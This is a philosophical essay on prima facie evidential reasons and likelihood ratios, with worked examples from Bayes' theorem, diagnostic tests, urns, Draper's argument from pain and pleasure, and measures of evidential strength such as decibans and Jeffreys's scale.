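# Prima Facie Evidential Reasons: When an Observation Is More Probable on One Hypothesis Than on Another

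## What does it mean for an observation to be more probable on one hypothesis than on another?

An observation gives a prima facie evidential reason to prefer one hypothesis to another when it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. Water on the kitchen floor is more probable if a pipe has burst than if the plumbing is sound, so the water is a reason to suspect the pipe. *Prima facie*, Latin for "at first sight", means that the reason suffices unless some other consideration outweighs or cancels it, as the sight of an overturned bucket would.

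Doctors reason in this way from symptoms, juries from testimony and scientists from experiments, mostly without assigning numbers. The theory behind this reasoning is a small part of the probability calculus. Philosophers and statisticians disagree a good deal about what else a person needs before believing the hypothesis that the evidence favours, but they agree on the arithmetic, which is easy to get backwards.

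### Two probabilities that look alike

Let H be a hypothesis and E a statement reporting some piece of evidence. The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H|E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that E is:

P(H|E) = P(H & E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the definition with J. Doe, a randomly chosen member of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of them died that year. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, of whom 1.36 million died. Let H be the hypothesis that Doe died in 2000, and E the information that Doe was 75 or older. Then P(H|E), the death rate among people 75 or older, is 1.36 million divided by 16.6 million, or 0.082. P(E|H), the share of the dead who were 75 or older, is 1.36 million divided by 2.4 million, or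 0.57. Mistaking the second figure for an old person's chance of dying would overstate the danger about sevenfold.

Statisticians call P(E|H), the probability of the evidence on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, the "likelihood" of H. The encyclopedia entry calls the word an unfortunate choice that is now unavoidable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the reason: the hypothesis makes the evidence likely, to whatever degree, but the phrase suggests the reverse. A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be extremely improbable. The likelihoods of rival hypotheses also don't have to add up to 1. For example, the probability that Doe was old is 0.57 if Doe died and about 0.056 if Doe lived, which add up to about 0.63.

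*Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze 2022) argues that a person can know the likelihood P(E|H) without knowing how probable the hypothesis is. This matters because nobody knows the probability of most interesting hypotheses, and defining P(E|H) as P(E & H) divided by P(H) seems to require knowing P(H) first. But although P(E & H) and P(H) together determine P(E|H), a person can know P(E|H) without knowing either of them. Suppose the hypothesis is that 25 per cent of philosophy undergraduates are introverts, and the evidence is that a randomly chosen one is an introvert. The content of the hypothesis is enough to tell us that the likelihood is 0.25, even if we have no idea whether the hypothesis is true. Some logicians instead take conditional probability as the basic notion, governed by its own axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* does. The apparent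 need to know P(H) first then hardly arises.

It matters that the reply works, because likelihoods are what people who disagree about a hypothesis can most often agree on. Two researchers may disagree widely about how many undergraduates are introverts and still both accept the likelihood of 0.25. For this reason, scientists often design experiments so that the hypothesis either entails the result or gives it a definite probability.

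### Bayes' theorem and its odds form

The probability of a hypothesis before one takes a given piece of evidence into account is its prior probability, P(H). Its probability afterwards is its posterior probability, P(H|E). Bayes' theorem connects the two by way of the likelihood, and it takes two lines to prove. Multiply out the definition of conditional probability in each direction:

P(H & E) = P(H|E) × P(E)

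P(H & E) = P(E|H) × P(H)

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides are equal, and dividing both by P(E) gives the theorem:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

It is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric. Richard Price presented Bayes's essay on the subject to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death.

The awkward term is P(E), the probability of the evidence whichever hypothesis is true. To work it out one must take every possible hypothesis, multiply its prior by the likelihood it gives to E, and add up the products. For a patient who either has a disease or does not, that is easy. For a theory of gravitation it would require a list of all the alternatives to the theory, including those that no physicist has thought of. A comparison of two hypotheses avoids the difficulty altogether. Let H1 and H2 be hypotheses that cannot both be true, write the theorem once for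 each, and divide the first equation by the second. P(E) stands under both and cancels:

P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The odds between two hypotheses are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which many writers call the Bayes factor. So the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If the two hypotheses are the only possibilities, odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x / (1 + x), so odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.8.

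We can check this with the J. Doe example. The prior odds of death were 2.4 to 272.6, or about 0.0088. The likelihood ratio is 0.57 divided by 0.056, a little over 10. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 0.089. Counting directly gives the same result, since 1.36 million older people died and 15.24 million did not.

The evidence enters this equation at one place only, in the likelihood ratio. When the ratio is greater than 1, the odds shift towards H1 wherever they stood before, provided both hypotheses had some probability to begin with. In that sense an observation more probable on H1 than on H2 favours H1 over H2. (That favouring consists in nothing more than this is a further thesis, the law of likelihood, and a disputed one.)

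Favouring is a relation between evidence and two hypotheses, and evidence can favour one over the other without raising the probability of either. *Probabilistic Models of Evidence*, part of Skillful Reasoning's online text, illustrates this with missing car keys. The owner has mislaid them, a relative has borrowed them, or a thief has taken them, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The owner then sees the car in the drive, which has a probability of 1 if the keys are merely mislaid, 0.25 if a relative has them, and 0.01 if a thief does. Seeing the car lowers the probability of borrowing from 0.4 to about 0.2 and the probability of theft from 0.2 to about 0.004, so it is evidence against both. But it also raises the odds of borrowing over theft from 2:1 to 50:1, so it strongly favours borrowing over theft, even though the owner should now think that neither happened.

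### A test for a disease

The statistician Richard Royall used a diagnostic test to show what a likelihood ratio does and does not establish. The test is positive with probability 0.95 if the patient has the disease and 0.02 if the patient does not. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, so the result is 47.5 times as probable if the disease is present as if it is absent.

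The two figures for the test are not enough to determine how probable it is that this patient is ill. Suppose first that the disease is rare and the prior probability is 0.001. The prior odds are then 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 47.5 gives 47.5 to 999, or about 0.0475, so the posterior probability is 0.0475 / 1.0475, or about 0.045. The patient is very probably healthy. This is less strange when we count people. Among 100,000 such people, 100 have the disease, and 95 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 who do not have it, 2 per cent, or 1,998, also test positive. In all, 2,093 people test positive, and only 95 of them are ill.

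Now suppose that the patient belongs to a group in which one person in five has the disease. The prior is 0.20, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 47.5 gives posterior odds of 11.875 to 1, or a probability of about 0.92. The same positive result has raised the odds by the same factor as before, but the first patient's prior was much lower. With this test, a positive result makes the disease more probable than not only if the prior is above about 0.021.

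A negative result has a probability of 0.05 if the disease is present and 0.98 if it is absent, so it favours absence by a factor of 19.6, whereas a positive result favours presence by a factor of 47.5. A single figure for a test's "accuracy" cannot show how strong each outcome is as evidence, so each needs its own calculation.

Titelbaum (2024) makes the same point with a test whose positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9. Someone who starts with even odds should end at 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If the prior is one in a thousand, the same result raises the probability of disease to just under 1 per cent. Titelbaum notes that no rearrangement of Bayes's theorem removes the prior from the calculation of the posterior.

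### Two senses of "intrinsically probable"

Philosophers sometimes write that an observation is "intrinsically" or "antecedently" more probable on one hypothesis than on another. They mean that one judges the probability of the observation from the hypothesis and background information, which is what both sides take as known, and sets aside two other things.

The background must exclude the observation itself, even though we usually know it by the time we make the comparison. If the background included the observation E, then E would have a probability of 1 on every hypothesis consistent with it, every likelihood ratio would be 1, and no observation could favour one hypothesis over another. A doctor who has read a positive test result must still ask how probable that result was for a patient with the disease and for a patient without it. The background must also exclude the rest of the evidence.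 If the patient also has a fever, the fever may well bear on the diagnosis, but we leave it out when we ask how probable a positive test is on each hypothesis alone. How the fever and the test then combine depends on whether the presence of one alters the probability of the other.

Whether an observation is more probable on one hypothesis than on another depends heavily on background claims. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on inductive logic stresses, a blood count bears on a diagnosis only through further claims about how each possible disorder affects blood counts. These claims have to be the same on both sides of the ratio. A doctor who assumed a careful laboratory when working out P(E|H1) and a careless one when working out P(E|H2) would get a number that does not compare the hypotheses. Where to draw the line between evidence and background is partly a matter of convenience.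 Swinburne (2002), in *Bayes's Theorem*, gives the example of a hypothesis about how neon behaves at low temperatures. Measurements on neon are the evidence, and what physicists know about other gases can go into the background or count as evidence too.

The intrinsic probability of a *hypothesis*, by contrast, is the probability it has from its content alone, before any evidence for or against it. Swinburne reaches it by removing everything from the background knowledge except logical truths. On his account, it then depends on how much the hypothesis claims, since a bolder claim has more ways of being false, and on how simple the hypothesis is. Other philosophers deny that such probabilities have correct values. Intrinsic probability in this sense is only one kind of prior. The figure of 0.001 for the rare disease is also a prior, but it comes from counting patients, not from the content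 of the diagnosis.

Swinburne also discusses a case in which the two senses differ completely. One can draw infinitely many curves through any finite set of points on a graph. If each curve is a hypothesis about the law behind the data, every one entails the points and so gives the evidence a probability of 1. The points therefore favour no curve over any other. If a smooth line is still more probable than one that swings wildly between the points, it must have had a higher prior probability. So the evidence can be intrinsically more probable on H1 than on H2 whether or not H1 is the more probable hypothesis to start with.

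### Evidence that is improbable on both hypotheses

Evidence can favour a hypothesis even if it is improbable on that hypothesis. Tokhadze gives the example of two people who both carry a rare gene variant, which one person in 10,000 has, and who are either siblings or unrelated. Siblings share half of their gene variants on average, so if the two are siblings, the probability that both carry this one is roughly 0.5 × 0.0001, or 1 in 20,000. If they are unrelated, it is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. The shared variant is very improbable on either hypothesis, but it is 5,000 times as probable if they are siblings, so it favours that hypothesis far more strongly than Royall's positive test favours disease.

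Tokhadze uses the example against a rule of thumb in significance testing, which is to reject a hypothesis when something happens that the hypothesis makes very improbable. Here the rule would reject the sibling hypothesis because of evidence that supports it. If the pair had an even chance of being siblings before the genetic result, the odds that they are siblings are now 5,000 to 1. The mistake is tempting because it resembles a valid argument: if H entails that E will not happen, and E happens, then H is false. But as the philosopher of science Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, if H only makes E very improbable, and E happens, it does not follow that H is very improbable.

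Another reason to distrust the size of a likelihood on its own is that it depends on how finely one describes what happened. Suppose a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses, and we compare the hypothesis that it is fair with the hypothesis that it has a three in four chance of landing heads. The exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about 1 in a million if the coin is fair and about 13 in a million if it is biased. The probability of getting 15 heads in any order is about 0.015 if the coin is fair and 0.20 if it is biased, so under this description the result no longer looks extraordinary on the bias hypothesis. But the ratio of the likelihoods is about 13.7 in favour of bias under both descriptions, because 15,504 sequences contain exactly 15 heads and moving from the first description to the second multiplies both likelihoods by that number.

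## Why is the reason it gives only a prima facie one?

If the prior probability of disease is low enough, a patient who tests positive on Royall's test is still very probably healthy. Even the patient from the high-risk group is probably healthy if a more reliable test then comes back negative. The reason is only prima facie because a likelihood ratio leaves out how probable the hypotheses were beforehand and what else we know, and either of these can reverse the conclusion the ratio suggests on its own. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross popularised the term "prima facie".

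### Duties, presumptions and overriding reasons

Suppose I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way I could prevent a serious accident by stopping. I ought to stop, but the promise still counts. Ross (1930) calls keeping it a "prima facie duty" in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, meaning that it would be my actual duty if the act were not also of some other morally significant kind, in this case leaving people to be hurt. He worried that the phrase suggests a first impression that may turn out to be an illusion, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), some commentators read these duties as reasons to be weighed against one another, and Ross himself sometimes wrote of a promise as a reason for keeping it.

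Many philosophers now call a reason of Ross's kind *pro tanto*, Latin for "to that extent". Kearns explains in *Bearing the Weight of Reasons* that a pro tanto reason to do something counts in favour of doing it, though not necessarily decisively. But something that seems to be a reason at first sight may turn out not to be one.

The difference matters for evidence as much as for promises. Suppose two patients each have a prior probability of disease of one in a thousand and a positive test result on file. The first patient's result is genuine, but the rarity of the disease outweighs it. The second patient's result belongs to someone else, because the laboratory swapped two samples. Both patients are probably healthy. Now suppose each takes the test again and gets a positive result, and the test's errors on the two occasions are independent. The first patient now probably has the disease,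 with odds of about 2.3 to 1, because the earlier result, though outweighed, had already multiplied the odds by 47.5. The second patient's probability of disease is only about 0.045, because the new result is the first real evidence in the case.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the theory of prima facie reasons in epistemology is mainly the work of John Pollock, who built on an idea of Roderick Chisholm's. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, contrasts prima facie reasons with conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions. A prima facie reason creates only a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and further information can defeat that presumption. If every swan I have seen is white, I have a reason to think that all swans are white. When I see a black one, I must give up that conclusion, but I can keep all my earlier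 observations. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses this to distinguish defeasible reasoning from deduction, in which nobody can rationally give up the conclusion without giving up a premise. Pollock's term is wider than Ross's. It covers reasons that stronger ones outweigh, and also reasons that lose their connection with the conclusion. For example, an object's looking red is a reason to think it is red until we learn that a red light is shining on it.

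Paul Draper, a philosopher of religion, applied the idea to comparisons of likelihood. In a 1989 article, he argued that what we know about pain and pleasure gives us a prima facie good reason to reject theism, meaning a reason that is sufficient unless other reasons override it.

A reason must be stronger to be sufficient for belief than to be sufficient in ethics. A trivial promise settles what I should do if I have no reason to break it, but slight evidence doesn't settle what I should believe, even with no opposing considerations, because I can suspend judgement. Pollock draws a related contrast between action and belief. It is reasonable to pick at random between two picnic sites when the considerations for them are exactly balanced, but not to pick at random which of two equally reliable friends to believe when they disagree about whether it is raining. So an observation that is 1.1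 times as probable on H1 as on H2 is a pro tanto reason to prefer H1, but hardly a prima facie reason to reject H2. The useful definition for evidence is therefore Draper's, widened so that other considerations may cancel a prima facie reason as well as override it.

### The argument and its proof

Draper later set out his reasoning as an explicit argument, which the blog series *Draper on Pain and Pleasure*, from Secular Frontier, reproduces. In general terms, and with the premises in a slightly different order, it runs:

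1. We know that E is true.
2. E is much more probable on H1 than on H2.
3. H2 is not much more probable intrinsically than H1.
4. So, other evidence held equal, H2 is probably false.

The argument is sound arithmetic if H1 and H2 exclude each other. Let L be the likelihood ratio of H1 to H2. Let k be the head start that H2 had, P(H2) / P(H1), so that k is 5 if H2 was five times as probable as H1 before the evidence. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds of H1 to H2 are R = L / k. In other words:

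P(H1|E) = R × P(H2|E)

Two hypotheses that exclude each other can't have probabilities that add up to more than 1:

P(H1|E) + P(H2|E) ≤ 1

Putting the first line into the second gives (R + 1) × P(H2|E) ≤ 1, and therefore:

P(H2|E) ≤ 1 / (1 + R)

If L is greater than k, then R is greater than 1 and the probability of H2 is below one half. For example, if E is 100 times as probable on H1 as on H2, and H2 had a head start of 5, then R is 20 and the probability of H2 is at most 1/21, a little under 0.05. But if E is only 10 times as probable on H1 and H2 had a head start of 50, then R is 0.2 and the probability of H2 can be as high as 5/6. In that case E still favours H1, but H2 may very well be true.

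Both comparative premises use the word "much", and the argument works only if the ratio required in step 2 is sufficiently larger than the ratio allowed in step 3. If "much more probable" in step 2 means at least ten times as probable, and step 3 allows H2 to be at most three times as probable as H1 before the observation, then R is at least 3.3 and H2 has a probability of at most 0.23. If step 3 allowed H2 to be ten times as probable, the premises would show only that H2 is no more probable than not.

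This upper limit is often well above the actual probability. In the example of the missing car keys, seeing the car in the drive left the odds of borrowing over theft at 50 to 1, so the formula puts the probability of theft at no more than 1/51, or about 0.02. The actual figure was about 0.004, because most of the probability belonged to a third possibility, that the owner had mislaid the keys. For given odds of H1 over H2, third possibilities can only make H2 less probable.

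Whether the hypotheses exclude each other matters little when R is large, but more when R is close to 1. If both could be true, P(H1|E) would still be at most 1, so P(H2|E) would be at most 1/R. This raises the limit on P(H2|E) only from 0.048 to 0.050 when R is 20, but from 0.4 to 0.67 when R is 1.5.

Let F be the rest of what we know that bears on the matter. To take F into account, we multiply R by a further ratio, the probability of F on H1 and E divided by its probability on H2 and E. "Other evidence held equal" means that we treat this further ratio as 1. If F is actually forty times as probable on H2 and E as on H1 and E, then odds of 20 to 1 for H1 become odds of 2 to 1 for H2.

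When this happens, P(H2|E) doesn't change. The proof is deductive, so more evidence can't refute it. We have to give up the step from "H2 is improbable given E" to "H2 is improbable given everything we know". Pollock's swan example has the same structure, since the earlier sightings stand and we give up only the conclusion. This also explains why outweighed evidence keeps its force, much as a broken promise does for Ross.

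A verdict that holds only while most of the evidence is set aside is still useful, because few people can assess everything they know at once. Perrine, in *Methodological Worries for Humean Arguments from Evil*, describes a "separate and compare" method, which Swinburne made popular in the philosophy of religion, in which one judges the force of each kind of evidence on its own and then puts the results together. On this method, some evidence makes a conclusion "prima facie reasonable" if it would make the conclusion reasonable were nothing else relevant to the question.

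### Premise or exception?

Draper did not use step 3 as a premise in 1989. The fourth part of *Draper on Pain and Pleasure* (2014) recounts that he doubted then that anyone could show theism to be intrinsically more probable than its rival, or the rival to be ad hoc, meaning contrived to fit the facts. He said this, and that the usual arguments for theism are far from compelling, in reply to those who might think that something overrides the evidence. So at that stage a high intrinsic probability for H2 was one of the exceptions covered by "unless overridden". In the later version, the arguer has to rule it out from the start.

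This choice affects who has to argue for what, though it can look like mere bookkeeping. Perrine observes, about a closely related choice, that a critic who thinks the rival hypothesis needlessly complicated will object to some premise wherever the point about simplicity goes. But the critic has to raise an exception, and the reason stands until someone does, whereas the arguer has to support a premise. A doctor who knows a test's error rates but has no idea how common the disease is would have a prima facie reason to diagnose it if the point is treated as an exception, but none if it is treated as a premise.

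The second arrangement seems better to me in one respect. As the proof shows, L alone puts no limit on P(H2|E), because k can be as large as we like. Without step 3, prima facie reasons would also be too easy to find. If we toss a coin 20 times and write down the sequence, someone can always propose that a hidden mechanism was set to produce exactly that sequence. The sequence has a probability of 1 on this hypothesis and about one in a million if the coin is fair, so every run of tosses would be a prima facie reason to reject fairness. The tiny prior probability of a mechanism set to that sequence would override each such reason, and the final answer would be right. But a prima facie reason is supposed to suffice in the absence of special circumstances, and a reason that is overridden every time does not.

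The 1989 arrangement gives people who agree about likelihoods but disagree about intrinsic probabilities a convenient way to state what E contributes in terms they can all accept. But they can also do that by stating the likelihood ratio, without calling it a reason to reject anything.

Draper's later views make step 3 easy to satisfy. He developed a theory of probability on which, according to Secular Frontier, the rival to theism is intrinsically much more probable than theism. If H2 is intrinsically no more probable than H1, then k is at most 1, and the likelihood ratio limits P(H2|E) to at most 1 / (1 + L). In a reply on the Internet Infidels website, Alvin Plantinga reports another version of the argument, in which Draper compares theism with naturalism, the view that nothing outside the natural world affects it. Draper argues there that naturalism is simpler than theism, has less content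 and predicts the evidence much better, and he concludes that theism is very probably false, all else held equal. Anyone who rejects his account of simplicity and content can accept the comparison of likelihoods and still reject the conclusion.

### Preferring, rejecting and believing

The argument's conclusion, "H2 is probably false", is easily read as saying more than the premises support. Preferring H1 to H2 means thinking H1 more probable than H2. Rejecting H2 means thinking it improbable, and believing H1 means thinking it at least probable. An example adapted from Royall shows how much these attitudes can differ.

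Three urns hold eight balls each. The first has two white balls, the second has one and the third has four. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball from it at random, and shows us that it is white. Each urn had a prior probability of 1/3, and the likelihoods are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. There are seven white balls in all and we were equally likely to see any of them, so the posterior probabilities can be read off by counting:

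| Urn | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 |

The white ball favours the first urn over the second by a factor of two, so we should now prefer the first to the second. But we should not believe that the ball came from the first urn, because its probability is only 2/7. That is less than the 1/3 it had before the draw, though the second urn's probability fell further, from 1/3 to 1/7.

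How probable H1 is depends on the hypotheses that the comparison leaves out. If Q is the probability, given E, that neither H1 nor H2 is true, then:

P(H1|E) = (1 − Q) × R / (1 + R)

For the urns, Q is 4/7 and R is 2, which gives 2/7 again. If H1 and H2 are the only possibilities, Q is zero, and a low probability for H2 means a high one for H1. If there are other possibilities, Q is as hard to work out as P(E), for the same reason. But the limit on P(H2|E) holds whatever Q is. This is why Secular Frontier describes Draper's argument as more an argument against theism than one for its rival. The rival may itself be improbable, in which case theism is even less probable.

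Rejection also comes in degrees. Perrine notes that some arguments of this kind aim to show that disbelief is reasonable, and others only that suspending judgement is. If R is 1.2, the probability of H2 is at most 0.45. That is a good reason not to believe H2, but on its own it is far too weak to justify confident disbelief.

The premises show that H2 is improbable given E, but they don't show that E made it improbable. Suppose that of 10,000 people, 500 have disease A, 500 have disease B, and the rest have neither. A rash appears in half of those with A, in 5 per cent of those with B, and in one in a thousand of the others. That makes 250 people with the rash who have A, 25 who have B and 9 who have neither. The rash is ten times as probable on A as on B, and the two diseases were equally common, so by the argument a person with the rash probably doesn't have B. Indeed, only 25 of the 284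 people with the rash have B. But that is about 9 per cent, and before the rash appeared the figure was 5 per cent. The rash is a strong reason to diagnose A rather than B, but it would be odd for a doctor to cite it as evidence that the patient doesn't have B, because it has nearly doubled the probability of B.

### Is a reason to believe simply evidence that raises a probability?

Some philosophers would say, more simply, that because the rash raises the probability of both diseases, it is a reason to believe that the patient has A and a weaker reason to believe that the patient has B. Two proposals suggest this view.

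In *Reasons as Evidence*, Kearns and Star give a single account of reasons for action and reasons for belief: a fact is a reason for a person to do or believe something if and only if it is evidence that the person *ought* to do or believe it. They add that, given two further principles, a fact is an epistemic reason to believe a proposition if and only if it is evidence for that proposition. (An epistemic reason bears on whether the proposition is true, unlike a bribe for believing it.) Such a fact is a reason whether or not anyone knows it. If Bob's fingerprints are on the murder weapon, that is a reason to believe he is the murderer even before anyone dusts for them. Draper's first premise, that we know E, makes such a fact a reason that we *have*.

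Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, uses probabilities to make the notion of evidence precise. On what Nair calls the Bayesian Simple Theory of Reasons, P is a reason for someone to believe Q just when that person's rational confidence in Q given P is higher than their confidence in Q. The strength of the reason depends on how much more probable P is if Q is true than if Q is false. The comparison is therefore between Q and its negation rather than a particular rival.

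The Simple Theory is a good account of many pro tanto reasons, but not of favouring. The white ball lowers the probability that the first urn was the source, so on this theory it is no reason to believe that the ball came from there. It is still a reason to prefer the first urn to the second. A defender of the theory can reply that a preference is not a belief, and that the evidence simply counts less strongly against the first urn than against the second. That seems fair, but it means that a theory of reasons to believe single propositions doesn't explain the three-place relation in which evidence favours one hypothesis over another.

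A more troublesome case, which Nair credits to John Hawthorne, concerns evidence that makes a claim more probable but still leaves it more likely false than true. Suppose I think a horse has a 0.1 probability of winning, and I then learn that its objective chance of winning is 0.4. My confidence should rise to 0.4, so on the Simple Theory, what I have learned is a reason to believe that the horse will win. Yet it seems a strange reason to give for that belief, since a horse with a 0.4 chance of winning will probably lose.

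Nair is inclined to accept the result and finds it less damaging than it looks. Besides strength, reasons differ in how likely the conclusion they now support is to change as more evidence comes in. Writers on confirmation call this "resilience" or "weight". Nair doesn't develop the suggestion, but it might go like this. Once I know the chance, the horse's past form should hardly change my confidence. The news has raised my confidence but also fixed it at a level too low for belief, and perhaps we notice only the second effect.

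I doubt that this removes the oddity altogether. When a pro tanto reason isn't decisive, it is normally because an opposing reason outweighs it, as the accident outweighs the promise. But the news that the horse's chance of winning is 0.4 supports, by itself, a confidence of only 0.4. So even if the news is a pro tanto reason to believe that the horse will win, it isn't a prima facie reason in Draper's sense, because it wouldn't suffice for the belief even if nothing overrode it.

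The four-step argument gives the right answer about the horse. My odds on a win rise from 1:9 to 2:3, so the news favours winning over losing by a factor of six. But losing was nine times as probable as winning before the news. Step 3 fails, R is only 2/3, and the argument does not support the conclusion that the horse will probably not lose. If step 3 were only an exception, the news would count as a prima facie reason to reject the hypothesis that the horse will lose, and we would have to say that the low prior probability of a win overrode it.

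The horse example also counts against the principle, which Kearns and Star use to connect their two accounts, that evidence for a proposition is always evidence that one ought to believe it. Learning that the chance is 0.4 gives me evidence that the horse will win. But it is hardly evidence that I ought to believe this, because I can see that I ought not to. In a paper accepted in March 2026, Schneider objects more generally that reasons behave differently in deliberation from evidence about what we ought to do, and that the two bear differently on what we in fact ought to do or believe. Someone who takes these objections seriously can drop the "ought" and keep the simpler claim that a reason to believe a proposition is evidence for it, but they still need a separate account of when the evidence is enough.

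## How is the strength of the reason measured, and how often does strong evidence mislead?

The likelihood ratio is the simplest measure of how strong a reason the evidence gives for preferring one hypothesis to another. A positive result on Royall's test, for example, has a ratio of 47.5, but such a number means little unless we have a benchmark and know how often a ratio that high favours a false hypothesis.

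### Weight of evidence

Ratios are lopsided. Evidence for H1 can have any ratio above 1, while evidence for H2 has to fit between 0 and 1. A negative result on Royall's test favours absence of the disease by a factor of 19.6, but as a ratio in favour of disease that becomes 0.051. Logarithms remove the difficulty. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, gives that name to the logarithm of the ratio. Neutral evidence has a weight of zero, and evidence of equal strength for H1 and for H2 has weights that differ only in sign. Base 10 gives the weight in bans, each of which is ten decibans, and base 2 gives it in bits. For the positive test:

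10 × log₁₀(47.5) ≈ 16.8 decibans

log₂(47.5) ≈ 5.6 bits

The negative result has a weight of about −12.9 decibans.

The units come from Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and other British codebreakers scored the evidence for competing hypotheses about enemy messages. They called one procedure Banburismus because it used sheets printed in Banbury, and Turing took the name "ban" from it. He called the ratio the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis and did not mention Bayes, but when I. J. Good told him that the idea was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, he said he supposed it was.

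Turing modelled the deciban on the decibel. A decibel is about the smallest difference in loudness that people can hear, and Good thinks a deciban is about the smallest weight of evidence that people can detect. A deciban corresponds to a ratio of about 5/4, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.56.

Good also argues that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the right measure, not just a convenient one. He assumes that the weight of evidence for H depends only on how probable the evidence is if H is true and how probable it is if H is false. A jury, for example, would consider how probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty and how probable it is if the defendant is innocent. He also assumes that the posterior probability depends only on the prior and this weight. It follows that the weight must either always increase or always decrease as the likelihood ratio increases.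 If the weights of successive pieces of evidence must also add up, then the weight has to be the logarithm of the ratio, apart from the choice of unit. The proof is valid, but some Bayesians reject the assumption that the weight does not depend on the prior.

### What counts as strong?

Royall used two urns to illustrate how strong a given likelihood ratio is. One holds only white balls, and the other holds equal numbers of white and black. Someone chooses an urn and draws balls from it, replacing each before drawing the next. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1 from the all-white urn and 1/2 from the mixed one, so each white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three white balls in a row give a ratio of 8, Royall's benchmark for "fairly strong" evidence, and five give 32, his benchmark for "strong". The positive test is stronger evidence than five white balls in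 a row but weaker than six.

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and pioneer of Bayesian statistics, had earlier proposed a scale with five grades. The last column of the table gives the grade for each run of white balls.

| Ratio | Decibans | Jeffreys's description | White balls in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | 0 to 5 | Barely worth mentioning | 1 |
| 3.2 to 10 | 5 to 10 | Substantial | 2 or 3 |
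| 10 to 31.6 | 10 to 15 | Strong | 4 |
| 31.6 to 100 | 15 to 20 | Very strong | 5 or 6 |
| Over 100 | Over 20 | Decisive | 7 or more |

Royall's "strong" evidence is therefore "very strong" for Jeffreys, by a small margin. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, find no good argument for Jeffreys's boundaries, and the labels seem to be conventions. "Decisive" is particularly risky. Halpern and Pucella (2014), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, imagine a barrel that contains a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin. If we take a coin at random and toss 20 heads in a row, the ratio in favour of the double-headed coin is about a million, or 60 decibans, but the odds are still nearly a thousand to one that the coin is fair.

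Many scientists instead report the strength of evidence as a p-value, which is the probability, if the hypothesis under test is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one they observed. In coin tossing, a p-value of 0.05 cannot correspond to a likelihood ratio above 6.8, according to *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024). That is weaker evidence than three white balls, though people easily mistake a p-value of 0.05 for odds of 20 to 1 against the hypothesis.

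A statistically significant result against a hypothesis can even be strong evidence for it. Good describes a casino game in which players draw balls one at a time, with replacement, from an urn of 100 black and white balls. Suppose that 90,000 draws produce 45,300 black balls. If half the balls in the urn are black, the probability of a result at least this far from 45,000 is 0.0455, so by the usual standard the result is significant evidence against an even split. But the urn must contain a whole number of black balls, and the best-fitting alternative to 50 is 51, which would lead us to expect 45,900 black draws. The result is about 400 times as probable on an even split as on 51 black balls, and it is even less probable on any other alternative.

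### Three Bayesian measures

Bayesians also want to say how strongly evidence confirms a single hypothesis, and they have several ways to measure this. The three main ones are:

Difference: P(H|E) − P(H)

Ratio: P(H|E) / P(H)

Likelihood ratio against the negation: P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

For a positive result on Royall's test, they give:

| Measure | Prior of 0.001 | Prior of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.044 | 0.72 |
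| Ratio | 45.4 | 4.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 47.5 | 47.5 |

The measures always give the same answer about whether the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis. For a fixed hypothesis and prior, they also rank pieces of evidence in the same order of strength. But they give different results when we compare the two patients. The test result is much stronger evidence in the high-risk patient's case by the difference measure, about ten times as strong in the other patient's case by the ratio measure, and equally strong in both by the likelihood ratio.

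The difference measure shows how far the evidence moved the probability, which is often what matters for a decision. For instance, the expected benefit of treating a patient changes in proportion to that difference. Good objects that the measure treats a move from 1/2 to 3/4 as equal to a move from 3/4 to 1, although only the second makes the hypothesis certain.

The ratio measure shows how many times more probable the hypothesis has become. By Bayes' theorem, it equals P(E|H) / P(E), the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its overall probability. Its weakness is that it cannot exceed 1 / P(H). Conclusive proof of a hypothesis with a prior of 0.20 would score only 5, while the positive test scores 45.4 for a patient who is probably healthy.

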